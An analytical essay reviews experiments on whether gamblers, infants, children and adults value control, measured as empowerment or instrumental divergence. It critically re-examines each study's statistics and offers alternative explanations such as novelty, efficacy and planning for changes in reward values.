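Statisticians call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals the mutual information between action and outcome when the two actions are equally likely, because P*(s) is then the overall probability of each outcome. Each logarithm splits into log₂(1/P*(s)) minus log₂(1/P₁(s)) or log₂(1/P₂(s)). The first parts add up to H(S) and the second parts to H(S|A), and their difference is I(A;S). Empowerment is the largest I(A;S) that any mixture of the actions can give, so divergence can never exceed it. The two are equal whenever an even mixture gives that maximum.

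In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) asked 24 students to play slot machines in an imaginary casino. Two of the four machines gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time. The other two gave blue 70% of the time and red 30% of the time. (The colours and pairings are from one version of the game.) Participants practised until they could estimate all of these probabilities to within 20 percentage points.

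In each of 36 rounds, participants chose between two rooms with two machines each, then played six times in the chosen room. Some rooms had two machines of the same type, and others had one of each type. Each play produced a token. 70% of the time, the token showed which type of machine had produced it, and otherwise it was red and didn't reveal the type, so the mixed rooms offered 0.7 bits of control.

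In most rounds, when participants chose a room, green and blue tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, and every machine paid an average of $1.70 per play. The money was imaginary. The tokens' values changed every few rounds, always after participants had chosen a room. After a change, one type of machine might pay $2.30 on average and the other $1.60.

| | Two machines of one type | One machine of each type |
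|---|---|---|
| Outcome entropy, H(S) | 0.88 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Entropy once the machine is known, H(S\|A) | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Instrumental divergence | 0 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Average payoff when all machines pay equally | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Average payoff from the better machine when they differ | $2.30 or $1.60 | $2.30 |

When all machines paid equally, participants preferred the mixed room. The effect was large: the average preference differed from an even split by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores (Cohen's d = 1.02). Mistry and Liljeholm say they held outcome entropy constant, but their formula measures the entropy that remains once the machine is known. Total variety was higher in the mixed rooms, which could produce three colours instead of two. Ayal and Zakay had already found that people like varied bets, so the preference might have had nothing to do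 with control.

A second experiment, with 24 more students, addressed this problem. One of the two rooms was now always "self-play", in which the participant chose the machines, and the other was "auto-play", in which a computer alternated between them. Under auto-play, a mixed room had the same variety of possible tokens but offered no control. Participants preferred mixed rooms more when they could choose the machines themselves (d = 0.49). When the mixed room was auto-play and the room with identical machines was self-play, their choices were at chance.

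That last result could mean that a liking for variety and a liking for choice cancelled each other out. *The Influence of Schizotypal Traits on the Preference for High Instrumental Divergence* (Liljeholm, Mistry and Koh, 2018) makes this less likely. Its 60 participants showed the same pattern, but also showed no preference for self-play when both rooms had identical machines, so they apparently had little liking for choice in itself that could have cancelled out a liking for variety.

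### Did people give up money for control?

The 2016 study also included rounds in which the two rooms paid different amounts. The researchers valued the mixed room at $1.95 per play, assuming that participants would use its two machines equally. When the other room paid $1.60, participants strongly preferred the mixed room. When the other room paid $2.30, their choices did not differ reliably from chance. Mistry and Liljeholm interpreted this as people giving up money for control.

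A simpler explanation may be that participants cared only about money. In the mixed room, they could use the better machine every time and earn $2.30 there too. Someone who cared only about money would therefore prefer the mixed room to one that paid $1.60 and have no preference when the alternative paid $2.30. Participants behaved roughly this way. The 2018 study found a similar pattern. When the mixed room was self-play, participants' choices were at chance if the alternative had the higher average payoff. When the mixed room was auto-play, the computer alternated between machines, which did hold the room's payoff to the average, and participants chose the room that paid more.

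This doesn't explain why people preferred the mixed room when every machine paid $1.70, but the possibility of a change in token values might. After a change, a person in a mixed room would always have access to the better machine, whereas a room with two identical machines might have two bad ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, the mixed room would pay an average of $2.30 and the other room $1.95. Choosing the mixed room was therefore sensible insurance against a change, even for someone who didn't enjoy control.

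Norton and Liljeholm (2020), in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, analysed data from 26 people who played in a brain scanner for real money, up to $15 from one randomly selected round. Participants again preferred mixed rooms more when they could choose the machines themselves. The researchers compared a model that valued only average payoffs with one that also treated divergence as a reward. They also tested a model that assumed participants chose the better-paying machine as often as they actually did.

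The model with the additional reward fitted best in choices where one room offered real control. Its average score was 18.7, compared with 21.1 for the model that allowed for choosing the better machine and 22.3 for the model that used only average payoffs. (Lower scores are better, and the score penalises adjustable parameters.) Activity in two prefrontal areas also tracked the combined value of money and divergence. But all three models used the token values from the previous round, so none could represent a person preparing for those values to change.

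### Planning for changing values

Liljeholm (2022) tested this explanation directly in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*. The 120 participants, recruited online, kept their earnings from three randomly chosen rounds, up to $7. Pie charts showed how often each machine produced each colour, but participants learned what the colours were worth only after choosing a room. Some colours could lose them money.

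The study compared three models, all of which included past earnings and a possible liking for self-play. One added nothing else, and another added a reward for divergence. The "forward" model instead allowed each colour's value to range from a loss of $3 to a gain of $3. It valued a self-play room by the payoffs a person would get from choosing the better machine under each combination of colour values. In auto-play rooms, the possible gains and losses cancelled out.

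The forward model fitted people's choices best and earned the most in simulations. It fitted better than the divergence model very consistently (d = 2.07), but the scoring rule always penalised the divergence model for having an extra adjustable parameter. The forward model's advantage over the model with neither feature was smaller (d = 0.41) but still clear, and it is more informative because those two models had the same number of parameters.

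People also valued an increase in divergence more if it allowed them to avoid one colour completely than if both rooms already allowed this, although the two increases were about the same size in bits. This difference was reliable only when they could choose the machines in the room with more divergence. A person who wants to avoid losses has good reason to care about avoiding a colour, but divergence and empowerment give it no special weight.

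The overall preference was small. When both rooms were self-play, participants chose the one with more divergence 58% of the time, compared with 54% when both were auto-play (d = 0.20). This may be partly because the rooms offered so little control. The highest divergence was 0.20 in natural units, or 0.29 bits, less than half as much as in the earlier studies. Participants also avoided rooms with two identical machines even under auto-play, which neither the forward model nor the divergence model predicted.

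All of these follow-up studies found a preference for divergence when people could use it. But Liljeholm is an author of all of them, so replications by other laboratories would be valuable. The effects are also hard to compare, because the large effect in 2016 was a difference from chance, while most of the later ones were differences between self-play and auto-play.

In the 2018 and 2022 studies, people with more schizotypal traits, which resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, had a weaker preference for rooms with control. In the 2022 study, people who reported more unusual experiences were more likely to choose auto-play rooms with identical machines, which offered no control (r = 0.28). Liljeholm suggests that they may perceive control where there is none. If so, their experienced empowerment was higher than their actual empowerment, and the rooms would have seemed more alike to them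 than they were.

### Mutual information and flow

In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) studied how people feel during an activity rather than which activity they choose. They propose that flow, the feeling of being completely absorbed in a task, increases with the mutual information between means and ends. Empowerment partly inspired the theory, and Yiu and colleagues cite the results as evidence that empowerment is related to flow. But a "means" in this theory is a state the person is trying to bring about, such as a dart hitting the bullseye, not the action of throwing the dart.

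In most of the experiments, a tile appeared on a screen and players tried to press the space bar before it vanished. Hitting the tile changed their chance of winning a jackpot, which was worth 10 cents in the first experiments. Some tiles vanished after a quarter of a second, too fast for almost anyone to hit, and others after three quarters of a second, which is easy. By mixing the two, the researchers could set the hit rate anywhere from 20% to 80% without the players knowing. They also set the chance of a jackpot after a hit, from 60% to 100%, and told players what it was. If a hit won the jackpot 90% of the time, a miss won it 10%.

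After 50 rounds of each of two versions, players rated how immersive and engaging the game had been on a nine-point scale. The first two experiments included 365 and 249 people. In both, flow increased with the mutual information between hits and jackpots. The estimated average flow for each combination of settings had a correlation of 0.88 with mutual information. In the second experiment, players responded faster when mutual information was higher and were more likely to choose to play that version again, although their ratings of enjoyment did not rise reliably.

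Empowerment would rank some of these games differently. The player's only choice is whether to press the bar. If a hit always wins and the hit rate is 50%, this choice gives the player 0.32 bits of empowerment over the jackpot. At a hit rate of 80%, empowerment rises to 0.62 bits because pressing works more often. But the mutual information between hits and jackpots falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, because players can usually expect a hit and so learn less from getting one. The theory therefore predicts less flow at the 80% hit rate, even though players have more control.

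The third experiment separated flow from control more clearly. Players hit half the tiles and won 10 cents for every hit. In one version a miss cost nothing, and in another it always cost 2 cents. In the "mixture" version, a miss had an equal chance of costing nothing or 2 cents, and the colour of the tile showed which. The extra outcome raised the mutual information from 1 bit to 1.5 bits but gave players no more control, since they could not choose between the two kinds of miss. Even so, flow was about 0.3 points higher in the mixture version than in either of the others.

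Producing the means oneself does seem to matter. In the fourth experiment, 941 people either played the tile game or watched it, and flow increased with mutual information only for the players. But players didn't need real influence over the result. In the fifth experiment, 397 people played Rock, Paper, Scissors and a simpler game called Odds vs. Evens against a computer that chose at random. By the researchers' calculation, Rock, Paper, Scissors had 1.58 bits of mutual information, because the two players' hands together determine whether the result is a win, a loss or a draw. Odds vs. Evens, which has no draws, had only 1 bit.

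Players rated Rock, Paper, Scissors about 0.6 points higher for both flow and enjoyment, although it paid less on average. Their empowerment over the result was zero in both games, because every choice had the same chance of winning against a random opponent. The games differ in other ways, such as how many hands a player can choose from, so mutual information may not be the whole explanation.

Melnikoff and colleagues speculate that flow directs people towards activities where they can learn a connection between actions and desired results. If so, people might become absorbed wherever such a connection appears to exist, including in games of pure chance. Melnikoff and colleagues give the example of slot machines. The symbols on the reels determine the payout, so the mutual information between symbols and payout is high, but the player has no control over the symbols.

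### Control, choice or future flexibility

A liking for choice in itself is the weakest explanation of the gambling results. In earlier experiments, pigeons, rats, monkeys and people often preferred to choose freely even when the rewards were the same. But people in the 2018 study valued choosing when it could affect the outcome, and had no preference for it when the machines they could choose between were identical.

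It is hard to tell whether participants valued control for its own sake or for its future uses. In all the gambling studies, the tokens' values changed, so control had a practical use. The forward model's success suggests that participants were preparing for these changes. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference for control might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed the same.

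A better test would tell participants that every token will always be worth the same amount, so control can't earn them anything. If they still preferred the mixed room when they could choose the machines, but not when a computer chose, planning for changes in the game would no longer explain the preference. Charging a small fee for the mixed room would show how much they valued the control. Even this might not completely separate the two motives, because people's wants change constantly in everyday life, so a habit of keeping options open could persist in a game where it has no use.

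## What do infants seek when their movements make things happen?

The gamblers in Liljeholm's studies may have wanted control because the value of their tokens kept changing. Three-month-olds are unlikely to be planning for such changes, but they will work hard to make a mobile move. They might like to watch it moving, they might enjoy having any effect (efficacy), or they might want a choice of effects (empowerment). Some infant experiments can separate the first explanation from the other two, but hardly any can separate efficacy from empowerment.

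### A ribbon and a mobile

*Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) traces the method to Carolyn Rovee-Collier, who was trying to study for her exams while her six-week-old son cried. She tied his foot to his mobile with the silk belt of her dress. He kicked more when the belt connected him to the mobile and stopped when it didn't.

In the standard experiment, the infant lies in a crib with a ribbon around one ankle. For the first three minutes, the baseline, the ribbon is tied to an empty stand, so kicking has no effect on the mobile. The experimenter then ties the ribbon to the mobile for nine minutes, so that the mobile moves in proportion to the kicking. Rovee-Collier and Gekoski called this arrangement conjugate reinforcement in their 1979 review. For the last three minutes, the ribbon is tied to the empty stand again. In the early experiments, infants two to three months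 old doubled or tripled their rate of kicking within a few minutes of the ribbon being tied to the mobile.

The psychologist Jean Piaget had seen his two-month-old son wave his arms when strings connected them to toys, and took the waving for an expression of joy. But Rovee-Collier's infants kicked mainly with the leg tied to the ribbon, and switched when she moved the ribbon to the other leg, which general excitement wouldn't explain. Later studies differ on whether infants can single out one limb at three months or only at four.

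An ordinary liking for moving mobiles could explain all of this. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated infants that learned by reinforcement, with no representation of cause and effect, and these also moved more once their movements had a result. When the team disconnected the mobile for real infants, their brain activity showed a response typical of violated expectations, and the limb that had controlled the mobile moved in a burst. Infants therefore seem to predict the result, but they could do so without wanting it for the sake of control.

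Many infants never learn the connection. Researchers usually count an infant as having learned only if it kicks at least one and a half times as much as at baseline, and a meta-analysis found that they had excluded 15% of infants for failing to learn. Some studies excluded as many as half. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, point out that the effect is weaker in laboratories than in infants' homes. One laboratory study lost 70% of its infants by the final phase, compared with at most 5% in similar home studies. So the results mostly describe infants who stayed calm and discovered what their kicks did.

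*Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) found the same basic effect in three-month-olds in Tajikistan who were growing up in a gahvora, a traditional cradle that restricts movement. They kicked more than at baseline, starting in the second block of the connected period.

### Smiles and brief glances

Rovee-Collier came to think that control itself "seems to have become the reward", rather than the particular effects it produced. The best evidence for this is where infants looked and when they smiled. In experiments by Watson (1972) and Papousek and Papousek (1975), infants turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on a pattern of lights. According to Yiu and colleagues, infants kept turning their heads even when they no longer watched the display, apart from a brief glance to check that the action had worked.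 Infants in Watson's study also smiled and cooed when their actions consistently moved the mobile, but not when it moved independently of them.

An infant who hardly looked at the lights would have little reason to continue if seeing them were the whole reward. The glances fit efficacy and empowerment better, since both require the infant to notice the result. However, a habit can persist after its reward has lost its appeal, and a glance may be enough reward for a bored infant.

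Cushing (1987), in *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers*, gives more details of a related study by Watson and Ramey. For ten minutes a day over two weeks, two-month-olds had a mobile that they could control, one that moved regardless of what they did, or one that stayed still. Mothers of the infants with control reported a great deal of smiling and cooing, and two of them said that their baby's first broad smiles came while playing with the mobile. In a later laboratory test, the infants who had watched a mobile they couldn't control failed to learn to control one, while both other groups succeeded. They failed again six weeks later. (Other researchers have found this kind of interference in some conditions but not in others.)

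*Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy* (Watson, Hayes and Vietze, 1982) describes an eight-month-old girl whose development was at the level of a six-week-old. She learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow, and at the same time began to smile at the mobile and her mother, which she had never done before. The study followed only this child and had no comparison, so the mobile's movement might have been enough to make her smile, whether or not she controlled it.

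Smiling is hard to interpret because control also changes what an infant sees. In a 1979 experiment by Rovee-Collier and Capatides, five of ten infants smiled or cooed at a mobile that responded to their kicks, and none did so at a second mobile, which never moved. Even when both mobiles move, an infant's kicks make the one they control move irregularly. A 1974 study found that infants pay more attention to irregular movement than to regular movement when they control neither.

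Researchers can remove this problem with a yoked control, in which one infant receives a replay of the effects that another infant produced, with the same timing. They can also take control away while the stimulation continues. DeCasper and Carstens let newborns switch on a recording of singing by changing how they sucked. Newborns who had controlled the singing fussed and cried when it no longer depended on them, but those who had never controlled it didn't mind. Since the singing continued, a liking for the sound can't explain the distress. Efficacy, empowerment and frustration at a broken expectation can each explain it.

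Cushing wanted a more direct measure than smiles, so she let 21 children aged 12 to 51 months choose between two panels that showed slides of cartoon characters. Pressing the first panel changed its slides, while the second panel's slides changed at the rate the child had set on the first, whatever the child did. The children showed no preference, but they may not have noticed the difference, partly because they could press the second panel too. Singh had found a preference in 1970 among children about six years old, who could get marbles by pressing a lever or receive them at the same rate by sitting in another chair. They got significantly more of their marbles by pressing the lever. Pressing it had only one kind of result, so efficacy explains their choice at least as well as empowerment does.

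### Moving and keeping still

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, recorded movements much more precisely. They tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months, along with a mobile, 100 times a second. At first the mobile was still. Then an experimenter made it turn independently of the infant's movements. Next, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor that controlled a motor, so that stronger kicks turned the mobile faster. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons and the mobile stayed still. The connected phase lasted up to six minutes and each of the others up to two.

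When the experimenter turned the mobile, the infants' feet moved 34% less than at baseline, so the sight of a moving mobile doesn't simply excite infants into kicking. Sloan and colleagues also treat this as a challenge to the idea that the mobile's movement is a reward, but that seems too strong. An infant who lies still to watch a mobile may be enjoying it. Rewards strengthen the actions that produce them, and in this phase kicking didn't move the mobile.

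Once connected, the infants moved in bursts with a median length of 3.2 seconds, separated by pauses with a median of 2.3 seconds. The mobile stopped when the foot did, so each pause interrupted the display. But an infant has to pause to find out whether its kicks turn the mobile, because during constant kicking the mobile would look the same if it ran by itself.

The mutual information between kicking and the mobile's turning shows the same trade-off. It is zero for an infant who never stops kicking, just as it is for a dial left at one setting. If the mobile responds perfectly, an infant who kicks half the time sees half as much movement as one who never stops, but the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. An infant whose bursts and pauses all had the median lengths would move 58% of the time, which gives 0.98 bits.

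Sloan and colleagues conclude that infants probe their connection to the mobile in this way, and Yiu and colleagues regard the alternation as a strategy that increases empowerment. But a reflex could produce the same rhythm. Infants tended to freeze when the experimenter turned the mobile. If they also freeze when their own kick turns it, the mobile will stop, and they will start moving again. One boy whom the researchers analysed in detail showed this pattern in his first minute of connection. He could have learned just as much from his pauses even if he didn't pause in order to learn.

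Tcaci Popescu and colleagues also mention that infants might stop and start because it is an efficient way to collect rewards. This makes sense when one sharp movement sets off a fixed burst of lights, because moving for longer produces no more of them, but it makes less sense for Sloan's mobile, which turned only while the infant kept moving.

The boy's later behaviour is also a test of the three explanations. After a lull of about 25 seconds, he began to move almost continuously, at widely varying speeds. About three minutes into the connected phase, he settled into short, strong kicks that reliably turned the mobile about twice per burst of movement. *Infant Exploratory Learning* describes a similar sequence, in which infants try out a wide range of movements and then exploit the ones that work. An infant who valued varied control for its own sake would have reason to keep producing different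 results. Settling on one good result fits efficacy, or a liking for a fast-moving mobile, at least as well as it fits varied control. This weakens Yiu and colleagues' argument that infants vary their actions instead of converging on one that works, although one case is not enough to refute it.

After the experimenters detached the ribbons, the feet that had been connected still moved 10.3 metres a minute, compared with 6.4 in the first minute of connection. Sloan and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to recover the lost connection, which is plausible and consistent with the burst of movement in Zaadnoordijk's study. But no comparison group went through the same phases without ever having control, so some of the increase may have been restlessness.

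### Any effect, or a choice of effects?

A mobile that moves in proportion to kicking gives the infant an attractive sight, a reliable effect and a range of effects at once. An experiment to separate these would need several mobiles that turn equally often but differ in what the infant can control. Suppose an infant can keep still or kick with three different strengths, each of which can produce its own speed.

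| Mobile | What the infant determines | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Replays another infant's session | Nothing | 0 |
| Turns at one speed after any kick | Whether it turns | 1 |
| Turns at a random speed after any kick | Whether it turns | 1 |
| Turns faster after stronger kicks | Whether it turns, and how fast | 2 |

Comparing the first mobile with any of the others tests whether infants want more than the sight of movement. Efficacy predicts that they will like the last three equally, and empowerment predicts that they will prefer the last. If infants like variety, they should prefer the third to the second. The classic experiments compared something like the last mobile with a mobile that was still or that an experimenter moved. That comparison can show that infants are sensitive to control, but not whether they care how many effects they control.

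Tcaci Popescu and colleagues used a setup closer to the third mobile. Their six-month-olds wore a bracelet on each wrist, and a sharp movement of one arm set off half a second of lights and sounds on both. Each time, the bracelets played one of six patterns at random, so infants could control when a pattern played but not which one. A control group received matched stimulation that did not depend on their movements. The infants with control showed signs of noticing it within the first minute, so they evidently don't need graded effects to detect a connection.

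An earlier study from the same laboratory used graded effects. It tested 104 infants aged four, six and eight months, who could make a cartoon face move in proportion to the movement of one arm. They didn't move their arms significantly more overall than infants without control, although their activity rose faster and they favoured the arm that controlled the face. The researchers changed several things between the two studies, including where the stimulation appeared, so the difference in results doesn't establish that infants prefer simple on-off effects. Infants may also find a connection easier to notice without enjoying it more.

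McKirdy and Rovee (1978), in *The efficacy of auditory and visual conjugate reinforcers in infant conditioning*, let 27 three-month-olds produce sights, sounds or both. The infants learned equally well in all three conditions. Empowerment predicts this result, but so does the view that infants seek effects of any kind. Under empowerment, if a sound and a movement both follow the same kick, the sound adds little or nothing to the number of outcomes the infant can choose between.

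The behaviour that looks most like a search for varied control appears at around one year. Gopnik cites Piaget's "tertiary circular reactions", in which infants systematically vary what they do to an object and produce varied results. A child who only wanted to have an effect could repeat the same action, but a child who wanted novelty would also vary it. Piaget's observations therefore can't rule out novelty-seeking without a comparison toy whose results vary at random. Yiu and colleagues' star machines allow that comparison, though only with much older children.

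### Perfect and imperfect contingency

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, found that five-month-olds preferred watching something else to watching a live video of themselves. This suggests that infants don't simply prefer the most reliable connection between action and outcome, since they control their own bodies more reliably than anything else.

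The infants sat facing two screens for four minutes. One showed their own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs. All wore yellow booties, and each infant's live picture became the recording for the next, which kept the amount of movement similar across the group. Twenty infants aged five months spent 65% of their looking time on the recording. Another twenty wore a large bib that hid their legs, so they could only compare the screens with what they felt, and they spent 66% on the recording. In a third experiment, twenty more infants wore the bib, and the recording showed their own legs from a few minutes earlier. They spent 69% of their looking time on it, so infants weren't just recognising their own legs or clothes.

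Twenty-nine three-month-olds did the version with another infant's legs and the bib. On average, they spent 47% of their looking time on the recording, but only three divided their looking nearly evenly. Fourteen mostly watched themselves and twelve mostly watched the other infant. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants of this age are in transition between interest in themselves and interest in others, but acknowledge that some may simply have favoured one side.

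In 1999 Gergely and Watson built on this by proposing that, from about three months, infants turn from perfect contingency to contingency that is high but imperfect. This would direct them towards other people, since a mother often responds to a smile, but not every time and not always in the same way. The 1985 experiments are only indirect evidence for this proposal, because the recordings had no contingency at all. Infants who prefer no contingency to perfect contingency might not prefer a high but imperfect level to both.

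Empowerment doesn't predict the five-month-olds' preference. Calculated from the screens alone, it is high for the live picture and zero for the recording, so infants should have preferred the live picture. The prediction is less clearly wrong if we count everything the infants sensed. They could already feel what their legs were doing, so the live picture gave them almost no more information about their own actions. Neither screen then adds much empowerment, so infants should have had no preference, but they strongly preferred the recording. They also don't seem to have been checking whether they could control the other infant's legs, because in the first experiment their interest in the recording was as high in the last minute as in the first. Novelty is a simpler explanation, since the recording kept showing movements that the infants couldn't feel.

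Empowerment could explain a preference for imperfect contingency when the less reliable option offers more outcomes, as a responsive person does. Variety can outweigh noise, as it did with the ring dial. Suppose a rattle always makes a noise when shaken and is silent otherwise, which gives the infant 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose also that a father has a different response to each of four signals from his baby, gives the right one 85% of the time, and otherwise gives one of the other three at random. He gives the baby 1.15 bits, despite his mistakes. An experiment could therefore hold the number of responses constant and vary only their reliability. If infants still preferred the less reliable partner, empowerment could not be the reason.

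### Learning causes from other people's actions

Infants' own movements can teach them only about causes within their reach. Yiu and colleagues think that causal understanding starts with the child's own actions, extends to the actions of other people, and only later includes events that nobody causes. Their main evidence for the second step is a 2012 study by Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik.

In one study, two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against one block, which made a light come on, and against another block, which did nothing. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car against the block that worked. Other children saw the car move and the light come on in the same way, but nobody touched the car. These children learned to expect the light, since they looked towards it when the car moved, but they did not push the car to turn the light on. By about age four, children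 can work out what to do from events that happen without anyone acting.

Mutual information alone can't explain the difference. If the car goes to each block half the time, its path and the light share 1 bit whether or not a hand pushes it. The hand adds an action, which is reasonable to care about on Woodward's account of intervention. A car that moves by itself might be driven by the same hidden mechanism as the light, while a person's decision to push it is less likely to share a cause with the light. The toddlers may have been sensibly cautious about this possible confounder.

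They may also just have been copying the hand, whereas children who saw the car move by itself had to think of pushing it. To separate these explanations, a person could steer the car by remote control and then leave the child with the car but not the remote. A child who had learned from the person's intervention should push the car by hand, although nobody had demonstrated pushing. Even then, the experiment would measure what toddlers can infer about causes when an adult asks for a result, not whether they seek control on their own.

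## Do children and adults prefer controllable variety to either alone?

The star machines separate control from variety, which a crib mobile combines. In the first of two studies, Yiu and colleagues showed three of these machines to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. When they had to make something specific, most adults and about half of the children picked the machine that lets its user choose the star's size. When choosing a machine to keep for play, adults also preferred that one, but children chose all three about equally often.

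### Three star machines

Participants had to make stars for an "elf boss". Each machine on the screen had a large, a medium and a small slot, and putting a star into a slot produced a new star.

- The one-size machine made the same size from every slot. For 46 of the children and half of the adults it made only large stars, and for everyone else only medium ones.
- The matched machine made a large star from the large slot, a medium star from the medium slot and a small star from the small slot.
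- The random machine made all three sizes, regardless of the slot.

A narrator dragged stars into the slots and said each time whether the star had grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Participants saw three stars from every slot, 27 in all. Nobody told them how the machines worked, but all the stars stayed on the screen, so they could look for patterns without having to remember anything.

The table gives the bits for someone who has understood the machines. The last column counts leaving the machine alone as a fourth action.

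| Machine | Variety of sizes | Variety left once the slot is known | Empowerment if the person must use it | Empowerment if they may leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Random | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 1 |

Either way, empowerment is highest for the matched machine and equal for the other two, so it can't explain why someone would prefer the one-size machine to the random one, or the reverse. Efficacy could explain a preference for the one-size machine, because it is reliable, and novelty could explain a preference for the random one.

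### Making stars, hats and light bulbs

After the demonstration, participants used the machines to make things they had not seen before. For the first task, the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. The right answer was the new slot on the matched machine, which 46% of children and 81% of adults chose. Someone who knew to use the new slot but picked the machine at random would have been right a third of the time. The published test statistics imply that 42 of the 80 children chose the matched machine (five of them with the wrong slot), 22 chose the one-size machine and 16 chose the random one.

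Next, participants had to make three large, three medium and three small hats, using any of the twelve slots. Children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. The random machine never counted as suitable, even though it would sometimes have made the right hat by luck. Children did better than the 22% that picking slots blindly would give on average. They also did better than the stricter baseline of 44%, which is the expected score for someone who always used a slot of the requested size but chose the machine at random. This baseline is higher partly because the one-size machine makes one of the three sizes correctly.

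The last task changed the feature as well as the object. Participants learned that the machines could also make light bulbs, and had to make one bright bulb and one dim one. To do so, they had to guess that a slot for large stars would make bright bulbs.

| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Blind choice of slot | Right size of slot, random machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bulb, if the one-size machine made large stars | 72% | 77% | 42% | 67% |
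| Bright bulb, if the one-size machine made medium stars | 58% | 70% | 8% | 33% |
| Dim bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% | 33% |

The first row is weak evidence that anyone understood the machines, since either reliable machine could produce a bright bulb. The other two rows are stronger evidence, because only the matched machine would work.

Adults chose the random machine 5% of the time for the extra-small star, 8% for the hats and 15% for the bulbs. Children chose it 20% to 23% of the time for each. Yiu and colleagues write that children making hats preferred the random machine to the one-size machine, but their statistics imply the opposite. Children's preference for the matched machine was stronger when the alternative was the random machine (z = 6.24) than when it was the one-size machine (z = 3.15). This makes sense because the one-size machine was right for a third of the hats, while the random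 machine was never a good choice.

### The right tool for the job

These tasks show that many children understood the machines well enough to use them in new ways, but not that anyone wanted empowerment. Suppose a participant cares only about filling the elf boss's order for a small hat. The matched machine will make it every time, the random machine one time in three, and the one-size machine never. The participant will choose the matched machine even if they get no satisfaction from having a choice of sizes.

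The informative orders are the ones that both reliable machines could fill. If the one-size machine makes large things, it will make a bright bulb as reliably as the matched machine. Anyone who still prefers the matched machine is either choosing variety they don't need for that order or sticking with a machine that worked before. Yiu and colleagues combined these orders with the others when they tested which machine people preferred for bright bulbs, so their test doesn't isolate a preference for unneeded variety.

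*Children use both controllability and variability for generalization* (Yiu, Majhi and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract about the same study, reports that participants of all ages "overwhelmingly preferred" the matched machine for the new tasks. That is fair for the adults but too strong for the children, since fewer than half of them found the right slot for the extra-small star.

### A machine to keep

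At the end, the researchers asked participants which machine they would keep if they had to "work to make new things", and which if they could be "given more things to play with". Neither question named a particular thing to make, so the answers come closer to showing what people want from a machine.

| Machine kept | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
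| Matched | 39 (49%) | 25 (31%) | 90 (75%) | 71 (59%) |
| One-size | 25 (31%) | 27 (34%) | 22 (18%) | 25 (21%) |
| Random | 16 (20%) | 28 (35%) | 8 (7%) | 24 (20%) |

(The paper prints 66.7% for adults who would keep the random machine for work, which is impossible if 75% chose another machine. The test statistic corresponds to 8 adults out of 120, so the figure should be 6.67%. The statistics also supply the numbers that the paper doesn't give as percentages.)

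Adults preferred the matched machine for both purposes, as empowerment predicts. For work, however, adults who didn't choose the matched machine favoured the one-size machine over the random one by 22 to 8. If they had been indifferent between those two, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Children leaned the same way, by 25 to 16, but that difference could easily be chance.

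Empowerment is a special case of a more general preference, in which a person likes each bit of variety and dislikes each bit of unpredictability that remains after they choose a slot. If the like and the dislike are equally strong, they cancel out for the random machine, and the person ranks the machines as empowerment does. If the dislike is stronger, the one-size machine comes second and the random machine last, as happened when adults chose a machine for work. When adults chose one for play, those two machines were nearly level at 25 and 24, which fits an equally strong like and dislike.

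Modirshanechi (2025) proposes a measure that could break the tie. It defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards "that have yet to be announced", roughly like a worker waiting for the elf boss's next order. The measure depends on which actions are available, which outcomes a person can be certain of achieving and which are only possible. An adjustable parameter, which can differ between people, sets how much each of these matters. In an experiment where participants chose between possible and certain access to future rewards, the measure predicted more than 80% of their decisions. The star machines offer a similar choice, since the one-size machine guarantees one size while the random machine can produce any of three. However, the adjustable parameter lets the measure fit either preference, which makes it less useful for predicting what people will do.

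Even the question about work doesn't isolate a wish for control. Someone who expects orders for different sizes has a practical reason to keep the matched machine. Participants had also just spent the session filling such orders and may have chosen the machine that had worked best for them.

The question about play has a different problem, because a child who hears "more things to play with" may think about the toys that come out rather than about operating the machine. If children like big stars, those whose one-size machine made large ones should have kept it more often than those whose machine made medium ones. Yiu and colleagues could check this in their existing data.

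### Why did children choose all three for play?

The children may have had preferences even though their choices split evenly. In a sample of 80, the 31% share who chose the matched machine for play is compatible with a true share from about 22% to 42%. The same split could also come from children who all guessed or from children with firm but different favourites, and averaging over ages five to ten could hide a change with age.

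Children used the random machine more than adults did in the tasks. Yiu and colleagues suggest this may be because children's answers were noisier or because children are especially sensitive to information gain.

Independent evidence supports noise as an explanation for the children's choices. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* found that children as young as eight could tell when their actions mattered, but explored more randomly than older participants. Children's choices for the extra-small star also suggest noise. Neither the one-size machine nor the random machine was a good choice for it, so children who guessed should have chosen the two about equally often, while children attracted to randomness should have favoured the random one. Slightly more children chose the one-size machine.

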